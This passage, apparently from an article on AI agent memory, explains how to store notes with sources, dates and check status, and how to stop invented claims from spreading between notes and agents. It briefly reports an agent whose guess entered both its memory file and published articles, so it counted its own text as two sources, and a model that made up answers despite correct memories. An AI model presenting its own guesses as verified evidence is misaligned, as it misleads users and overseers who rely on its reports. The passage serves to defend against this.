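| "The search found no university study of the trial" | Log entry for the search | Searched on 2 March | Supported |
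| "Free-bus trials are popular" | The model's recall | Written on 2 March | Unverified |

Saving a source with each note lets the agent check the evidence in a later session instead of relying on the note's wording. *Eywa* (2026), a memory system, stores the user's messages unchanged and links each accepted note to the message it came from. Before a note is saved, a program also checks the note's dates, numbers, web addresses and quotations against the original text.

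The date matters because a note can be true when the agent writes it and false later. The second note would mislead if a university published a study of the trial in April. Other notes may depend on the outdated one, so *PACMI* (2026) records these dependencies and passes any change in a note's status on to the notes that depend on it.

The check status keeps guesses separate from facts. *MemGuard* (2026) gives the example of a note that a user "has anxiety disorder", a diagnosis inferred from a much weaker remark. An agent should save an unverified note only if a later task is likely to need it, and should keep the label whenever it copies or summarises the note. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording who wrote each note and how it has changed.

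The agent must also never count its own earlier text as independent evidence. In the case Crosley describes, the memory file and the articles looked like two sources, but both came from the same guess. To apply the rule, a program follows each source back until it reaches something the agent did not write, such as a census table or a tool result. If it reaches only the agent's own text, the claim has no evidence. The program can recognise the agent's articles from the log of what the agent published, but may miss someone else's page that repeats them.

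*ConsistencyGate* (2026) has a model check several times whether the source supports a proposed note, and saves the note only if the average score is high enough. This reduces random errors but not those the model makes every time, because repeated checks by the same model don't add independent evidence.

Some false notes will still get into memory. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* recommends that when a check finds an invented claim, the software flag every note the agent wrote in that session and recheck those notes before any other agent reads them. The software should mark a false note as invalid rather than erase it, so that developers can trace where the error came from and which later work used it.

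Even a correct note doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, found that a model could still make up an answer when the right one was among the memories in its prompt. The agent should therefore compare any claim based on a note with the note's original source before releasing the claim.
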